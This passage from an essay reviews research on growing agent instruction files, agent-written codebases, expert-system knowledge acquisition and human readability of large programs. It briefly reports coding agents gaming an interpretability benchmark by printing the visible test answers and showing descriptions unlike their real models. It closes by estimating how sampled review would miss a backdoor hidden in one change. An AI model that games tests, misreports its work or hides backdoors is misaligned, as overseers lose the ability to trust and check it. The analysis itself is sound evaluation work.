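Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 of these instructions through the histories of 1,867 public projects. The number of instructions in a file grew by 226% on average over its recorded life, and the latest version of a typical file had 39.

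Files grow partly because people rarely delete old instructions. In Chakrabarti's model, the chance that an instruction will disappear at the next change to the file halves about every three changes. It is 5.8% when the instruction is one change old, 0.8% at ten changes and below 0.1% at twenty. An instruction that survives its first few weeks will probably stay. The model gives a simple formula for the number of instructions after t changes:

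size ≈ A × S × t + a constant

A is the number of instructions added at each change, and S is the share that nobody will ever delete, which Chakrabarti estimates at 74.5%. With 10 additions per change, the file will have about 10 × 0.745 × 100 = 745 permanent instructions after 100 changes, and the constant adds about a dozen recent ones that someone will still delete. The file keeps growing in the model because deletions don't keep pace with its size. If people instead deleted 3% of all instructions at every change, regardless of age, the file would stop growing at around 333 instructions, when they would be deleting about 10 per change, as many as they add.

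Real files don't all grow this steadily, because people sometimes discard most of a file and start again. About two-thirds of deleted instructions were lost in changes that removed at least three-quarters of the file, and the formula leaves these rewrites out. Files usually started growing again afterwards, and 60% of the instructions that people added back had been removed in a rewrite. R1 went through a similar cycle of rewriting and regrowth in 1980.

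Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why an instruction is there, which makes deleting it seem risky. The blank panel in slot 4 poses the same problem, because the maintainer can't tell its purpose from the rule. Testing doesn't easily solve this, because two instructions may do the same job, in which case harm appears only when both are removed. A maintainer might have to test every combination to be certain which instructions are unnecessary, and 39 instructions have about 550 billion combinations.

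The histories give this explanation some support. People deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, as they would if they still remembered why they wrote them. If people deleted instructions mainly because they were out of date, deletion should become more common as instructions age, but it became rarer. People may instead delete bad instructions early, so that the old ones left are useful. Chakrabarti tested a model of this kind and it fitted the data less well, although records of what people chose to delete can't show which explanation is right.

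### Writing down the reasons

To test the explanation directly, Chakrabarti took writing tasks with known instructions, hid the instructions and had agents reconstruct them. After each round, the agent received vague complaints, for example that the response had the wrong number of sentences. It could then add or delete instructions before a new agent took over for the next round. Some agents could attach a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that prompted it, a guess at the hidden requirement and the guesses already ruled out. Later agents could read the comments, but the model doing the writing tasks never saw them.

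After 51 rounds, the lists without comments were 211% longer than the original instructions, while the lists with comments were only 1.4% longer. But the originals had just two or three instructions each, so the lists without comments grew to only about six to nine. Both kinds of list satisfied 44% of the hidden requirements, about half as many as the original instructions did.

The content of the comments mattered. In a shorter version of the experiment, some agents read comments that belonged to other tasks. Their lists stayed just as short but satisfied 5.1 percentage points fewer of the requirements, apparently because the irrelevant comments encouraged the agents to delete instructions they should have kept.

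The lists grew more with stronger models. After 15 rounds without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5's lists were 68% longer than necessary, Sonnet 5's were 207% longer and Opus 5's were 572% longer. Comments helped Opus 5 most, but its lists were still about three times the necessary length. Chakrabarti ran this comparison only once for each task. If the result holds up, waiting for better models won't stop the growth, although stronger models may also be better at following long lists. Weng expects stronger models to manage more complicated programs, and they could do that while also making the programs needlessly complicated.

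An instruction file is only partly like a rule base. A language model interprets the instructions and may ignore one or follow it differently each time. A rule in a written program runs whenever its conditions hold, so a maintainer can record which rules run, find some that never do, and rerun saved cases after deleting them. Deleting a rule should therefore be safer than deleting an instruction, provided the saved cases cover what the rule was for. Programs can already contain comments, so the remedy isn't new. Comments go out of date when someone changes the code but not the comment. Chakrabarti's 51 rounds were too few, and the tasks too stable, to show how well agents would keep comments accurate.

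The projects these files belong to were also growing, so they may have needed more instructions. The records show that old instructions seldom disappear, but not how many were useless.

### A million lines with no human author

In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of much larger programs written entirely by agents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that OpenAI uses internally. Over five months, Codex agents wrote about a million lines, including the tests and documentation, while a team of three engineers, later seven, told them what to build. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. The agents made about 1,500 pull requests, or ten a day, so the average request accounts for more than 600 lines of the finished code.

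The team ran into both problems described above. They first put all their guidance into one big instruction file, which soon became "a graveyard of stale rules". They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of documents. Automatic checks test whether the documents are up to date and linked to one another, and an agent regularly looks for passages that no longer match the code.

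The code also got worse over time because Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including bad ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up low-quality code, but they couldn't keep up with the agents. They then wrote their preferences down as rules, such as using one shared tool instead of several homemade versions. Agents now search for violations on a schedule and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

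The engineers' most important measure may have been to divide each part of the product into fixed layers early on and restrict which layers could depend on which others. Automatic checks reject any code that breaks these restrictions. DEC tried to limit the effects of a change in a similar way when it rewrote XCON in RIME, but a program can now enforce the limits on every change. Lopopolo says that engineers usually postpone this kind of structure until they have hundreds of colleagues, but that agents need it from the start.

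Anthropic's account, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a harder technical problem and is more open about where progress stopped. Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. In about 2,000 sessions over two weeks, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

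Carlini put most of the effort into tests and other feedback for the agents. At first the agents all got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, because it was one enormous task. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files, chosen at random, and had the new compiler handle the rest. If Linux failed to run, the fault had to involve the new compiler's files, and the agents could narrow the search by handing some of them back to GCC. For upkeep, one agent merged duplicate code, another criticised the design and a third maintained the documentation.

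Towards the end, the agents often broke existing functions when they added features or fixed bugs, even after Carlini introduced stricter automatic tests to block such changes. Several known limitations remained despite repeated attempts to fix them. The agents couldn't write a small enough version of one component needed to start Linux on some processors, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. The programs it produces are slower than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. Carlini thinks the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities.

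This resembles the point at which XCON became hard to change, but newer models have pushed the limit back. When Carlini gave the same task to earlier versions of Claude, Opus 4.5 wrote a compiler that passed large test collections but couldn't compile any big project, and Opus 4.6 wrote one that could compile Linux. The share of Cuadron and Gupta's chains in which Anthropic's models broke something fell by nearly half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, so a current model would probably get further before stalling.

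Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarises an outside review of the compiler by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed, and argued that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates the writing of code. OpenAI's account has no comparable outside review, and both companies sell the agents they describe. Neither account reports how many regressions occurred or how long each change took as the program grew, figures that would show whether maintenance was getting harder.

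A compiler is also a favourable case, because its job is exactly defined and GCC can supply a correct result for almost any input. Few of the jobs that people now give to learned networks have such a reference. The OpenAI product had to satisfy real users, which is more typical, but it was five months old, whereas the estimate of XCON's churn dates from about seven years into its daily use. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the design of a program written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

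The OpenAI team also gave priority to Codex over human readers when organising its code, which matters for the proposal to replace learned networks with transparent programs. The engineers accept code that doesn't suit human taste if it is correct and future agents can work with it. Agents do almost all the reviewing, and people may read a change before it is added to the program but don't have to.

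## Whether agents escape the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

The agents that wrote Carlini's compiler already knew C from their training and could compare their results with GCC's. Builders of expert systems seldom had either advantage. In *Knowledge Engineering*, Buchanan and Shortliffe trace the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck to DENDRAL. To save memory, its developers gave it only the chemistry they thought it would need, and new test cases kept exposing gaps.

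A user could add a rule to MYCIN in a short exchange at a terminal. In one example, the user types four conditions in simple English: the organism is a gram-negative rod, it grows without oxygen, it came from the blood, and it probably entered through the gut. The user then types that the organism is probably a Bacteroides, with a certainty of 9 out of 10. MYCIN turns this into code and prints the rule back for approval.

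Most of the work came before and after this exchange. An expert proposed a change, and an engineer implemented it and reran old cases. The two discussed any errors, and then the expert tried new cases until another problem appeared. Even the certainty of 9 was hard to choose, because it made sense only relative to the numbers on similar rules. Buchanan and Shortliffe concluded that they had underestimated both the intellectual effort and how much an expert needed to know about the whole program.

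The bottleneck therefore consisted of at least five jobs, and language models don't help equally with all of them:

- finding knowledge that someone has already written down
- putting it in formal terms
- drawing out what experts know but haven't written down
- checking the result
- keeping it current

### Knowledge that someone has already written down

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that language models can now overcome the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck in science. Most explicit knowledge is in written texts, and until recently nobody could translate those texts into formal statements on a large scale. King proposes that a model translate them while other software checks each statement and links it to its evidence.

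Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested a simpler method, which takes the knowledge from the model itself rather than from documents:

1. A person names a topic, such as Plato, and sets how many related concepts to request and how many levels to explore.
2. The model returns a list of concepts and the relations between them, with short explanations.
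3. Ordinary code turns each item into a line of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. One line might state that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*.
4. The code repeats the request for each new concept, removes duplicates and checks the syntax of the finished file.

Garrido-Merchán and Puente used 25 topics from history, literature and philosophy, including the French Revolution and Franz Kafka, and got nearly 300 lines for each. They then compared ten random lines per topic with encyclopaedias and academic sources. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, 248 of the 250 lines were correct (99.2%), and with GPT-4.1, 249 were (99.6%). They don't say who checked the lines, or whether any specialists in these subjects were involved.

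Some of the lines were also very hard to get wrong. For each new concept, the code adds one line declaring it a concept and another marking it as related to the concept it came from. The accuracy figures count lines like these together with substantive claims about dates, authors or causes.

A second check compared 76 facts about four topics with Wikidata, a public database, and only 36 of them matched. Errors in the check caused many of the mismatches. A search for *Hamlet*, for example, found the 1948 film instead of the play. After correcting 24 such errors by hand and leaving out 14 facts that the check couldn't confirm or refute, Garrido-Merchán and Puente calculated an accuracy of 60 out of 62, or 96.8%.

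To show that the files worked as expert systems, Garrido-Merchán and Puente loaded files on 25 other topics into a Prolog engine and queried each one for any concept it contained. All the files passed. But this doesn't show that the files held the facts a specialist would need, or that they could answer a hard question by combining several facts. Project Halo's programs, by contrast, had to answer 100 new exam questions. Garrido-Merchán and Puente also didn't test how easily someone could maintain the files.

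Language models still save a great deal of time and money in collecting facts, at least well-known ones. They estimate that GPT-4.1 could produce about 25,000 facts in an hour for $10.50. At Cyc's rate of 12 minutes per assertion, people would need 5,000 hours to write that many. Project Halo's teams spent about $10,000 on each page of a textbook. Cyc's and Halo's statements were often more complicated than these facts, and Halo's budget also covered testing, but those differences can't account for most of the gap.

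### From facts to rules

Garrido-Merchán and Puente's method produces links between pairs of concepts, not rules with conditions. King points out that scientific claims often involve exceptions, uncertainty, timing or experimental conditions, which such links can't fully express. A doctor couldn't use a link between Bacteroides and the gut to identify an organism, even though the link would be true. The MYCIN rule is useful because it combines four conditions with the degree of confidence they justify.

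Language models can write rules like this quickly, as they did for court decisions in RuleChef. But Buchanan and Shortliffe found that the hardest part came earlier, when the expert and the engineer had to decide which concepts and relations to use. Garrido-Merchán and Puente made some of these decisions themselves by giving the system a list of relations such as "causes" and "influenced by". CLIPPER's tables also came with the columns already chosen, and its average error rose by only about one percentage point when researchers hid the column names.

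King concedes that models still make mistakes when they extract knowledge from papers, especially papers with complex tables, figures or unstated conditions. Unstated conditions are a particular problem for rules. If a textbook gives a formula without stating its limits, as with the weak-acid formula that failed in Project Halo, a model can translate the page perfectly and still produce a brittle rule.

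### Interviewing experts

A language model could also take over the knowledge engineer's interviews. *Data Therapist* (Shin, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with a human interviewer in accounting, molecular biology, political science and computer security. In each field, two experts spent 45 minutes explaining the same table of data to outsiders. One answered questions from OpenAI models and the other answered questions from a person. Both could also add their own notes.

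The experts later rated how informative each note was, on a scale where 1 meant common knowledge, 3 meant something most experts in the field would know, and 5 meant something only certain specialists would know.

| | Human interviewer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Total notes | 93 | 109 |
| Average rating of notes that experts added unprompted | 3.47 | 3.61 |
| Average rating of notes prompted by the interviewer | 3.74 | 3.11 |

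The experts gave more specialised knowledge in response to the human's questions than they volunteered, and less in response to the model's. The human tended to ask about variables that were still unclear, while the model mostly asked broad questions about what the data showed. Shin and colleagues think the model had trouble identifying what an outsider wouldn't know. The study involved only eight experts, and its models are now old, so a current model might do better. The study also collected notes about data, which someone would still have to turn into rules.

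Zou and Xu (2026) argue in *BC Protocol* that a good interviewer should understand the subject well enough to follow the expert, but not so well that the steps the expert skips seem obvious. They call this "calibrated ignorance". A language model trained on most of the textbooks may lack it. Their method uses a human interviewer, so it doesn't test whether a model could do the job.

Zou and Xu tried the method on themselves. Xu, the expert, explained 20 judgements about fiction in conversation with Zou and wrote 20 explanations alone. Three language models then scored the explanations from 1 to 5. The conversations scored 4.80 for natural reasoning, against 1.30 for the written explanations. But explanations scored higher on this measure if they included hesitation and self-correction, which people usually remove when they write. The scores were almost equal, at 2.85 and 2.88, for how well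 the expert stated assumptions that usually go unsaid, which matters more for writing rules. The written explanations also contained more information for their length.

### Learning from what experts do

Recordings of experts at work may be a better source of expert knowledge than interviews. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with maths lessons for young children. Other researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and written a three-step guide to answering a child's mistake. Cho and colleagues gave 320 recorded conversations to GPT-4o, each with a novice's and an expert's reply to a mistake, and asked it to describe how the experts decided what to say.

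They then gave different guides to 357 people with no experience of tutoring maths, while another 99 worked without one. GPT-4o rated the usefulness and caring of their replies to new mistakes on a scale from 0 to 10. Without a guide, novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. The gap was 0.43 points with the interview guide and disappeared with the guide based on recordings. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the recordings did no better than the interview guide, so the recordings had helped.

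Most of the improvement over the interview guide was in caring, and the difference in usefulness could have been chance. The guide based on recordings had separate steps for acknowledging the child's effort and ending with encouragement, while the interview guide listed encouragement among ten possible strategies. Expert tutors could surely have said that they praise effort, so the improvement may have come from GPT-4o writing a clearer guide rather than uncovering tacit knowledge. The novices also used their own judgement to follow the guide, whereas a written program would need rules for recognising what a particular child had tried to do.

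When recordings aren't enough, an agent can ask an expert about specific decisions. In *SYNACT* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026), an agent attempts each task eight times. Software then looks for points where the agent chose different actions in the same situation, and measures how much information the choice gives about the final result. Suppose four attempts at a database question use one table and get one answer, while the other four use a second table and get a different answer. The choice of table determines the result, so it scores 1 bit, the maximum for two options. If both tables had led to the same answer, the choice would score zero and there would be no reason to ask the expert about it.

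This scoring doesn't require knowing which answer is right. The expert sees the highest-scoring decisions together, writes a rule, usually two to four lines long, and describes the mistake it should prevent. Liu and colleagues tested four models on four sets of tasks, and accuracy rose in all 16 combinations. The average gain was 8.3 percentage points after one round and 11.7 points at the best of ten rounds.

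However, the "expert" was Claude Opus, a stronger language model, so the experiment doesn't show how well a busy human would do. The agents also retried tasks with the rule only when the benchmark had marked their first attempt wrong. When Liu and colleagues applied the rule to every database task, 32 to 36 answers that had been right became wrong. An agent in ordinary use would have more trouble avoiding such errors, because it wouldn't know which of its answers were wrong to begin with.

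### Whether tacit skill can become rules

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no set of rules could contain what makes language models valuable. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose people could fully explain a language model.
2. They would then have a set of readable rules describing what it does with every input.
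3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. History shows that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't describe everything the model does, which contradicts the first step.

Cheng relies on much the same link between explanations and programs as Skalse, but denies that the readable programs exist, a question Skalse left open.

The proof fails at step 4. The historical record shows only that the expert systems people built were weaker than language models. A readable program with 100 million lines would count as an expert system in step 3, but nobody has built one, so the record doesn't cover it.

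The proof also does not fully support Cheng's conclusion. Even if no set of rules could reproduce everything a language model does, rules might cover many of its valuable abilities. For example, language models can sort and multiply, but short programs do both more reliably.

Cheng also draws support from tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and Cheng adds the story of Cook Ding, from the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, who carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pushed a moment earlier. Cheng argues that such knowledge is tacit because separate rules can't capture quantities that continuously affect one another, rather than because there is too much detail to write down or use in time, which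 is a common explanation.

A written program can contain equations as well as if-then rules, so it can handle quantities that continuously affect one another. Garnier and colleagues' controller for a film of liquid does this, and its main formula fits on one line. A neural network on a digital computer is also discrete, because it stores every number with limited precision, so if being discrete kept a program from ever capturing a continuous skill, the same would be true of a network.

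Anyone with a network's weights could write out its arithmetic as ordinary code that behaves the same way. Nobody could understand that code, so the dispute is about whether a *readable* program exists. Cheng nearly accepts this, granting that a thick enough manual could describe the cook's skill in theory, but a few paragraphs later calls the same task "impossible in principle".

Cheng also denies that a language model could explain itself, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem. That theorem limits what a formal system can prove, but it doesn't prevent a program from containing a complete description of itself. Programmers have written many programs that print their own source code.

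The evidence from Polanyi and expert systems therefore supports the narrower claim that experts often can't state the rules behind their skill. This matters less to a coding agent than it did to a knowledge engineer, because an agent can look for rules by trial and error, as Garnier and colleagues' agents did. Some skills may still have no rules short enough to read. The poor results on photographs are consistent with that, but they could also mean agents haven't found the right rules yet.

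### Checking the rules and keeping them current

Some checks were already automatic in the days of MYCIN. One program compared rules and reported contradictions, redundancies and missing cases. Another recorded how often each rule succeeded and found some that never succeeded. Those rules might cover rare diseases or contain a miscopied condition. A coding agent could write both programs in minutes.

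Such tools can find contradictions, but a false statement that contradicts nothing will pass. If 0.8% of 25,000 facts are wrong, as in the sample from Claude Sonnet 3.7, the file contains 200 errors. Checking a sample shows roughly how many errors there are but not where they are. Checking every fact, at one a minute, would take a person over 400 hours. King proposes testing claims against databases and the original evidence, but would send unresolved claims to people or to a laboratory.

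Keeping knowledge current raises similar problems. Garrido-Merchán and Puente mention a language model that still described Pope Francis as alive about two weeks after his death. An agent that can search the news would avoid this mistake, and one that reads product manuals could have written many of DEC's component descriptions. But it couldn't have learned from documents that factory managers wanted R1 to stop adding missing parts to orders, which became known only when someone complained. None of these experiments followed a body of knowledge for months while the facts or its users' wishes changed.

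### From stating knowledge to judging answers

McDermott spent months writing R1's first rules, and experts then had to check its output order by order. If an agent could write the rules in an afternoon, most of the remaining work would be checking, so experts would spend their time judging the program's answers instead of explaining how they reach their own.

This is often a good trade. A specialist who can't describe a skill may still recognise a mistake immediately, as the pathologists in Sydney did while reading reports they had to read anyway. In games and fluid simulations, where rules can be judged by a score, agents have discovered effective ones without interviewing anyone, so the bottleneck has largely gone for tasks like these.

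For many other tasks, the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck is now the feedback signal. Agents that revised medical images repaired far fewer bad results when they couldn't see the true score. Liu and colleagues' method can identify the decisions that matter without knowing the right answer, but an expert still has to say which choice was correct.

In some jobs, some of the feedback is never available. A bank learns whether the people it lends to repay their loans, but not whether the people it rejected would have repaid theirs. An agent maintaining the bank's rules could discover that one rule is too generous and never find out that another is too strict.

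## Whether people can still read a large program

The engineers behind OpenAI's million-line product can leave its code unread, but replacing a network with a written program makes sense only if people can read the program. Reading a program can mean at least three things:

- tracing, or following how the program reached one decision
- prediction, or working out what it will do with a new case
- foresight, or knowing what else will happen if someone changes it

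After order B failed, a reader could trace the failure in four steps. Predicting it was much harder, because nothing in the Fan rule pointed to a problem.

If every case triggers ten rules, the trace is ten rules long whether the program contains 100 rules or 10,000. To predict a new case, a reader has to find the right ten and be sure that none of the others applies. To foresee the effects of an edit, the reader has to consider every kind of case in which the edited rule runs, and what other rules do with its results. So a program can grow a hundredfold and remain easy to trace, while predicting new cases and foreseeing the effects of edits become impractical.

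Tracing a decision can also get harder when many rules contribute to it. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines three methods that build predictions from collections of rules, and finds that the predictions can be hard to reconstruct even when the rules are readable. For example, a lending program might add 0.5 points for an income above $30,000 and another 0.2 above $40,000, but subtract 0.4 if the income is above $35,000 and the job is new. An applicant with a new job and an income of $45,000 would get 0.3 points. Each rule is clear, but a reader has to combine all three to see how the program treats this applicant's income, and a real program might apply dozens at once.

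### The reasons missing from MYCIN

MYCIN was built so that users could trace its reasoning. During a consultation, it might ask whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. If the user typed WHY, MYCIN printed the rule that would use the answer. Typing WHY again showed what that rule was for. After three rounds, the user had traced the question back to a rule linking steroids to certain bacteria that cause meningitis.

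Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. The researchers expected this to be simple because MYCIN could already explain its reasoning, but its explanations were of little use to students.

One rule was that patients under eight shouldn't get tetracycline, an antibiotic. The rule didn't include the reason, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor needs to know this to tell when to break the rule, for example if the infection might kill the child and tetracycline would stop it.

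Another rule applied if the patient had meningitis, the meningitis was bacterial, the evidence was only circumstantial, the patient was over 17, and the patient was an alcoholic. Only the last condition was the medical evidence for the rule's conclusion. The first three set the context and controlled the order in which MYCIN pursued its goals. The rule's author assumed that children aren't alcoholics and added the age condition so that MYCIN wouldn't ask. A maintainer could safely remove that condition to cover a 16-year-old who drinks heavily, but nothing in the rule distinguishes it from a medical requirement.

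MYCIN also checked for alcoholism before steroids because it tried rules in the order people had entered them. A student might mistake this order for good diagnostic practice.

These gaps mattered for maintenance as well as teaching. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reports that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify. When researchers reorganised the rules for a successor called NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original writers to work out what the rules were for.

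Neches, Swartout and Moore (1985) proposed that developers record such reasons while they build a system, so that the system could use them in its explanations and maintainers could consult them later. But Clancey found that doctors very often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct. A memorable reason can also be false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose", an explanation biologists have since discredited.

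In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) later took the more modest view that recorded reasons don't prove a rule is correct, but help later readers interpret and improve it. Coding agents can write these reasons as comments with almost no extra work, and comments of this kind kept instruction lists short in Chakrabarti's experiment. But if an agent found a threshold by trying 500 values, the only reason it can truthfully give may be that this value scored best.

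### Experiments with human readers

Researchers have tested prediction much more than foresight. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) summarises older experiments in which people took longer over more complex rules. The size of a rule could also affect their accuracy and confidence.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some people could see it while others saw only its answers. The answers were the same for everyone.

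People who could see the two-fact formula were the best at predicting its answers. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, those who could see the eight-fact formula were the worst, behind even the people who couldn't see a formula, apparently because eight multipliers overwhelmed them.

Seeing the formula also made people less likely to correct its mistakes. Two of the apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the formula priced them far too high. The effect almost disappeared when a note pointed out that these apartments were unusual, which suggests that the details of the formula had distracted people from noticing this themselves. The participants were untrained members of the public, so a professional reviewer should be able to handle more than eight numbers, although details can distract professionals too.

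More recent work suggests that length alone doesn't determine whether people can predict what a program does. Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that people can predict an algorithm's behavior if it is "available, compact, and aligned". Roughly, people must already have the ideas the algorithm depends on, and those ideas must be brief enough to keep in mind and must match what the algorithm does. People's predictions were 85% accurate for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% accurate for others. Meeting only one or two conditions gave no clear benefit.

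A long program could therefore be predictable if one short idea sums up its behaviour. Anyone who knows that the Breakout program moves the paddle to where the ball will land can predict most of its moves without reading the code, but they wouldn't expect it to aim off-centre to break a loop. A short summary is least helpful for exceptions like this, and large rule bases tend to accumulate them.

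People may also believe they understand a program better than they do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants tried to learn an AI system's rule from explanations of its decisions. Fourteen people worked out the rule from fully correct explanations, and 17 did so from explanations that were 85% correct. Two of the 14 still got more than a fifth of their predictions wrong. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), 36 people found shorter versions of financial models easier to read, but those versions didn't always agree with the originals.

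These experiments didn't show people a proposed edit to a long program and ask them to predict which results would change, although a maintainer needs that kind of foresight most.

### Models designed for AI readers

If people can't read a large program, perhaps other agents can. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex design prediction methods for tables of data that would be accurate and easy for a language model to read. Each method had to print a description of the model it fitted to a table. The researchers scored the description by giving it to GPT-4o, without the underlying code, and asking questions about the fitted model's behaviour.

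One method might print

y = 2.98a + 1.97b + 0.03c + 0.01

One simple question is what the prediction is when a is 2 and the other inputs are zero. The answer is 5.97. The reader has to work backwards to answer others, such as which value of a gives a prediction of 8.95 when the other inputs are zero. The answer there is 3. A method's readability score is the share of such questions that GPT-4o answers correctly. The agents could see their scores on 43 tests while they worked, and the researchers kept another 157 for later.

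Across nine runs, the agents produced 467 working methods. One of the best, HingeEBM, was almost as accurate as TabPFN, a neural network for tables. It scored 0.71 for readability on the later tests, compared with 0.17 for TabPFN. Ordinary linear regression was about as readable as HingeEBM, at 0.69, but much less accurate. Agents that analysed data with the new methods also did 8–73% better on a separate benchmark, though another language model graded their work.

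The effect of size was inconsistent. On the original tests, GPT-4o answered a basic prediction question correctly for 90% of the methods, but only 24% when twelve inputs all mattered. On the later tests, it scored 90% with seven to nine active inputs, but 29% on a set of questions with two to four. The wording of the questions and the precision they required may have affected the results as much as the number of inputs.

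Some of the agents cheated by making their methods print the answers to the 43 tests. This became clear when those methods scored much lower on the later tests.

A more serious problem for transparency is that the description a method displayed was not always the model that made its predictions. HingeEBM prints a simplified equation but predicts with a more precise model. It is therefore not interpretable by construction, even with a high readability score, and its equation is the kind of added explanation that Rudin warned about. In eight of the ten methods that Singh and colleagues examined closely, the agents had optimised the display separately from the model.

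Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures readability for people, and they didn't test it with people. The agents' main technique was to set a fixed limit on the description's length, which would probably help people too. But a person is more likely than a language model to lose track of tedious arithmetic or eight multipliers, so a high score is weak evidence that people could follow the program.

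### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double pull requests per engineer. The developers reached it ten months later, when about 90% of pull requests carried a label for AI-written code.

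| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on roughly three a month but approved many more without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records don't show which.

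Pull requests with the AI label were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar result across 224 organisations. AI-written pull requests typically had a human review rate about 8 percentage points lower than others, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. The problem seems to be the amount of code rather than who wrote it. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

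The company saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and are weak evidence of whether the code will be harder to maintain. For ordinary software, a company might reasonably accept less human reading if nothing breaks, but that makes less sense for a program meant to replace a network with something people can read.

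How much time would full reading take? Suppose a careful reviewer gets through 200 lines an hour. This rate is an assumption, and real rates vary with the code and the reader. Multiplying the number of pull requests by their median size gives the monthly reading for one developer's work:

- before: 21.2 × 35 = 742 lines, or 3.7 hours
- April 2026: 44.3 × 61 ≈ 2,700 lines, or 13.5 hours

The true figures are probably higher, because a few very large changes can pull the average well above the median. The 3.6-fold increase doesn't depend on the assumed rate. Even so, 13.5 hours is less than two working days a month, so a company that cared enough could still read everything once.

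A team working at the pace of OpenAI's couldn't read all of its code. At 200 lines an hour, a million lines would take 5,000 hours to read. Seven engineers work only about 5,800 hours in five months, so they would have had time for little else. The 100 million lines that Segerie and Gédéon imagine for a human-like system would take one person about 250 years. A thousand people could finish in three months, but each would have read only a thousandth of the program, which isn't enough to foresee how the parts will interact.

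### What people can leave unread

Supporters of written programs can reply that nobody reads macOS from beginning to end either. Engineers working on such systems rely on modules, tests and, increasingly, AI reviewers. Each greatly reduces how much a person has to read, but the person then has to trust something else.

When a program is divided into modules, a maintainer can read one and rely on short descriptions of the others. If a million-line program consists of 200 equal modules, reading one takes 25 hours, compared with 5,000 for the whole program. The maintainer has to trust that the other modules match their descriptions. Ordinary software can check that modules exchange data only through approved channels, as OpenAI's does, but checking what the data mean is harder. If one module reports a patient's weight in pounds and another reads it as kilograms, both can follow the approved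 format and a dose based on that weight will still be wrong.

A maintainer who can't predict every effect of a change can partly make up for it by rerunning old tests. But the maintainer then has to trust whoever chose the test cases, which is risky if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests, as in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment.

AI reviewers can read all the code, but they are opaque networks, so relying on their judgement requires the kind of trust that the proposal was meant to remove. Developers seem reluctant to trust them. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% reported checking whether AI comments on the code they reviewed were valid. The results don't support the idea that AI review solves the problem of having too much code for people to read.

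AI reviewers are more dependable for finding faults in a program than for certifying that it has none. If a reviewer finds a patient for whom the medical program recommends homeopathy, anyone can run that case and confirm the fault. If it reports that no such patient exists, people have to trust the reviewer, unless it also supplies a proof that simple software can check.

People can also read a random sample of changes. Suppose a reviewer carefully reads 5% of them and recognises any problem they contain. If an agent has a bad habit that appears in 60 changes, the reviewer's chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If an agent hides a backdoor in a single change, the chance of seeing it is 5%.
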